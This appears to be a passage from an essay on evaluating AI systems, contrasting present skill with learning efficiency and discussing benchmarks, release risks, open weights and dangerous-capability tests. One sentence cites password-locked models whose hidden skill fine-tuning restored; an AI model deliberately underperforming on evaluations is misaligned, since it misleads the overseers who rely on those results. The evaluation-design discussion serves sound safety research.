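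The best evidence for a single quantity is that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Charles Spearman noticed this in 1904 and inferred a general factor behind all the tests. But in 2006 Han van der Maas and colleagues showed that the same pattern would arise if separate abilities helped one another to develop. Universal intelligence, Legg and Hutter's measure, depends on a choice of reference computer, and Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter showed that some choices put an agent that does nothing close to the top.

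This is a good reason not to read GPT-5's 57% as 57% of a mind. The score depends on giving every ability equal weight, which Hendrycks and colleagues describe as one reasonable choice among several. Skill-acquisition efficiency is hard to calculate, and it has the same problem when an evaluator averages it over many tasks. The problem mostly disappears on a single task, because a count of actions or database queries has a true zero and equal steps, so it makes sense to say that one system needed half as many as another. Most practical decisions need only comparisons of this kind.

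### Can it do a known job?

For a known job, skill is the measure to use, and the best evidence is a trial on a sample of the real work. Burnell and colleagues propose tests of general abilities, but say that these do not replace testing a system on the work it will do. Ability tests are more useful for explaining why a system failed.

In a known job, memorised answers are acceptable if customers keep asking the same questions. They become a problem when they answer questions that appear in the trial but not in the job.

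A trial should include the people who will use the system. Morris and colleagues rated the image generator DALL-E 2 as "Expert", but thought it might be only "Competent" in practice because most users found it hard to write good prompts. The trial should also compare the system with what it would replace. For a self-driving car, that may be drivers who have modern safety aids. Testers should measure speed too, since a program that fixes a fault in one minute is worth more than one that takes six hours.

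### Is it dangerous to release?

A decision to release a system has to consider what people could do with it afterwards as well as its present skill. Suppose a developer removes texts about dangerous pathogens from a model's training data. The model then does badly on questions about those pathogens, but a user could paste a textbook chapter into the prompt. If the model learns well from documents, the low score reflects missing information that a user can easily supply. To measure how much the model adds, evaluators would compare people who have both the chapter and the model with people who have only the chapter.

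Tools and light training can also raise a model's skill after release, as a better harness did for GPT-5.6 Sol and fine-tuning did for the password-locked models. How much this matters depends on who has access. If a developer publishes the weights, anyone with suitable hardware can fine-tune them, and the developer cannot take them back. A developer that keeps the weights on its own computers can restrict fine-tuning and withdraw the model.

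An evaluation should therefore report results for several levels of help. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) tests office work rather than dangerous skills, but its design shows how to do this. It scored 17 combinations of 11 models and four harnesses in two trials. In the first trial, an agent could submit its work once. In the second, an agent that failed received feedback on what was wrong and could try again. The second trial raised the share of completed work by a median of 5.3 percentage points.

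In a test of dangerous skills, the gap between a machine's results with and without feedback would suggest how much a determined user could add. How much feedback the test should give depends on the skill. Someone trying to break into a computer finds out quickly whether an attack worked, so a trial with feedback is realistic, but someone trying to make a pathogen may get no reliable feedback for weeks.

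Learning efficiency matters for safety because no test can include a document that nobody has written yet. Evaluators could invent a harmless task with a structure similar to a dangerous one, give the model a manual for it, and measure how much the model improves. A large improvement would be a sign that the model's dangerous skills might also rise quickly once better instructions became available.

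Neither measure covers what a system is inclined to do. Burnell and colleagues list a system's willingness to take risks and its agreement with human values as separate things to test. Morris and colleagues favour including dangerous capabilities in AGI benchmarks, with the tests isolated from the outside world. They warn that publishing such tests could help malicious people train systems to pass them.

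### How will it cope with unforeseen work?

When nobody can list the tasks in advance, the useful evidence is how fast a system improves and how long the improvement lasts. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) measures this improvement separately from the skill a system already had. Its six kinds of work include software engineering, forecasting disease outbreaks and exploring a database like the one in the four cases.

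In the database task, an agent answers 40 questions and may make up to 15 exploratory queries for each. Its reward is the share of those queries that it doesn't use, so an answer after three queries earns 0.8. The columns have names such as "vrf", which records whether a purchase was verified. An agent that remembers what these names mean can use fewer queries on later questions. Halfway through, the researchers rename tables and reformat columns, so the agent also has to abandon knowledge that no longer applies.

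Asawa and colleagues run each system with its accumulated experience and again with a fresh start on every question. The normalised gain is the share of the possible improvement that experience produced:

$$\hat{g} = \frac{\bar{r}^{\,sf} - \bar{r}^{\,sl}}{r_{max} - \bar{r}^{\,sl}}$$

Here $\bar{r}^{\,sf}$ is the average reward with experience, $\bar{r}^{\,sl}$ is the average without it, and $r_{max}$ is the highest possible average. If a system earns 0.4 without experience and 0.55 with it, and the maximum is 1, its gain is 0.15/0.6, or 25%. A system that earns 0.8 both times is better at the job but has a gain of zero.

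Claude Sonnet 4.6 achieved the largest gain, 25.4%, with the simplest method, which keeps the entire history in the prompt. When it had to keep its own notes instead, it gained 18.2%. ACE, a system that maintains a playbook of lessons, gained 8.6% and cost the most, at $62.80 per run. The agents often held on to early mistakes even after feedback showed their answers were wrong.

A large gain does not guarantee good work. Asawa and colleagues also score each system's final reward on a scale where 0% is what GPT-5.4 earns without experience and 100% is the maximum. Sonnet 4.6 with notes learned a good deal but scored only 3.5%, barely above GPT-5.4 without experience. An employer would need to see both the gain and the final score.

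*Continual Learning Exam* covers longer stretches of professional work. It has 120 sequences of five assignments, and an agent must pass each assignment to reach the next. The model's weights stay frozen, but the harness can store notes and reusable procedures. With feedback and a second try, the best system, Claude Code running Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the assignments and finished 23.3% of the sequences.

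These scores combine skill and learning. A system that passed 76% of the assignments it reached, and never improved, would pass about 47% of the total and finish about 25% of the sequences. Opus 5 got almost exactly these results. It may still have learned, since a steady pass rate could reflect learning if later assignments are harder. To find out, the researchers could compare its results on later assignments with and without the notes from earlier ones, as Asawa and colleagues do.

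An agent may also lose what it has learned. *PATH-Bench* (2026) tested eight agents on planned sequences of programming and tool-use tasks. Agents that improved right after a related task did not always keep the improvement, and later experience could change what they had gained. Filtering the past experience an agent used reduced forgetting. All eight agents ran on the same language model, so agents using other models may behave differently. A test of retention should at least return to the early tasks after the agent has done other work.

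Researchers disagree about whether notes and long prompts count as memory. Hendrycks and colleagues call them workarounds that hide the lack of it, and argue that long prompts are expensive and fail on tasks that need weeks of accumulated context. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its tools, because that is how people will use it. They concede that a model seems more intelligent when someone builds a better harness around it, much as a person does with a calculator. Testing the whole system seems right for predicting future work, provided the test is long enough to reveal the weaknesses Hendrycks and colleagues describe.

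### If skill is cheap enough to buy

Chollet objects that developers can increase a system's skill by training it on more data. One answer is that if training a system for a job costs less than the job is worth, its inefficiency matters only to the developer. Aguilera Briones considers a version of this objection, in which a system already does most of what an educated adult gets paid to do, and demanding that it also solve unfamiliar puzzles looks like raising the standard after the system has met it. He replies that this is an argument for choosing a different definition, and that people should make the choice openly.

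The objection is strong for common jobs that change slowly. If a company spends $10 million on training data for work that a million people do, the cost is $10 per worker. Programs can also sometimes produce the data, as they did for AlphaZero and NVARC.

The same $10 million would be far too much to spend on a job that five people do for a month. Most organisations have many tasks of that size, such as learning a company's filing system or a client's preferences. Each may be worth only a few hundred dollars, and the useful examples may exist only inside the organisation. When the database changes, some of the old examples become misleading.

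For some tasks, the data doesn't exist yet, so nobody can buy it. In the first week of an outbreak of an unknown disease, there may be only 50 recorded cases. Developers can train a model on earlier outbreaks and simulations, which may help a great deal, but the model still has to learn from those 50 cases how the new disease differs.

A defender of the objection can answer that developers will pay to make models better at learning. ORBIT did this on a small scale by training a model on several games so that it learned new ones faster. If that approach works broadly, developers can also spend money to overcome scarce data. But they would then be paying for skill-acquisition efficiency, and they would need to measure it to know whether the money was well spent.
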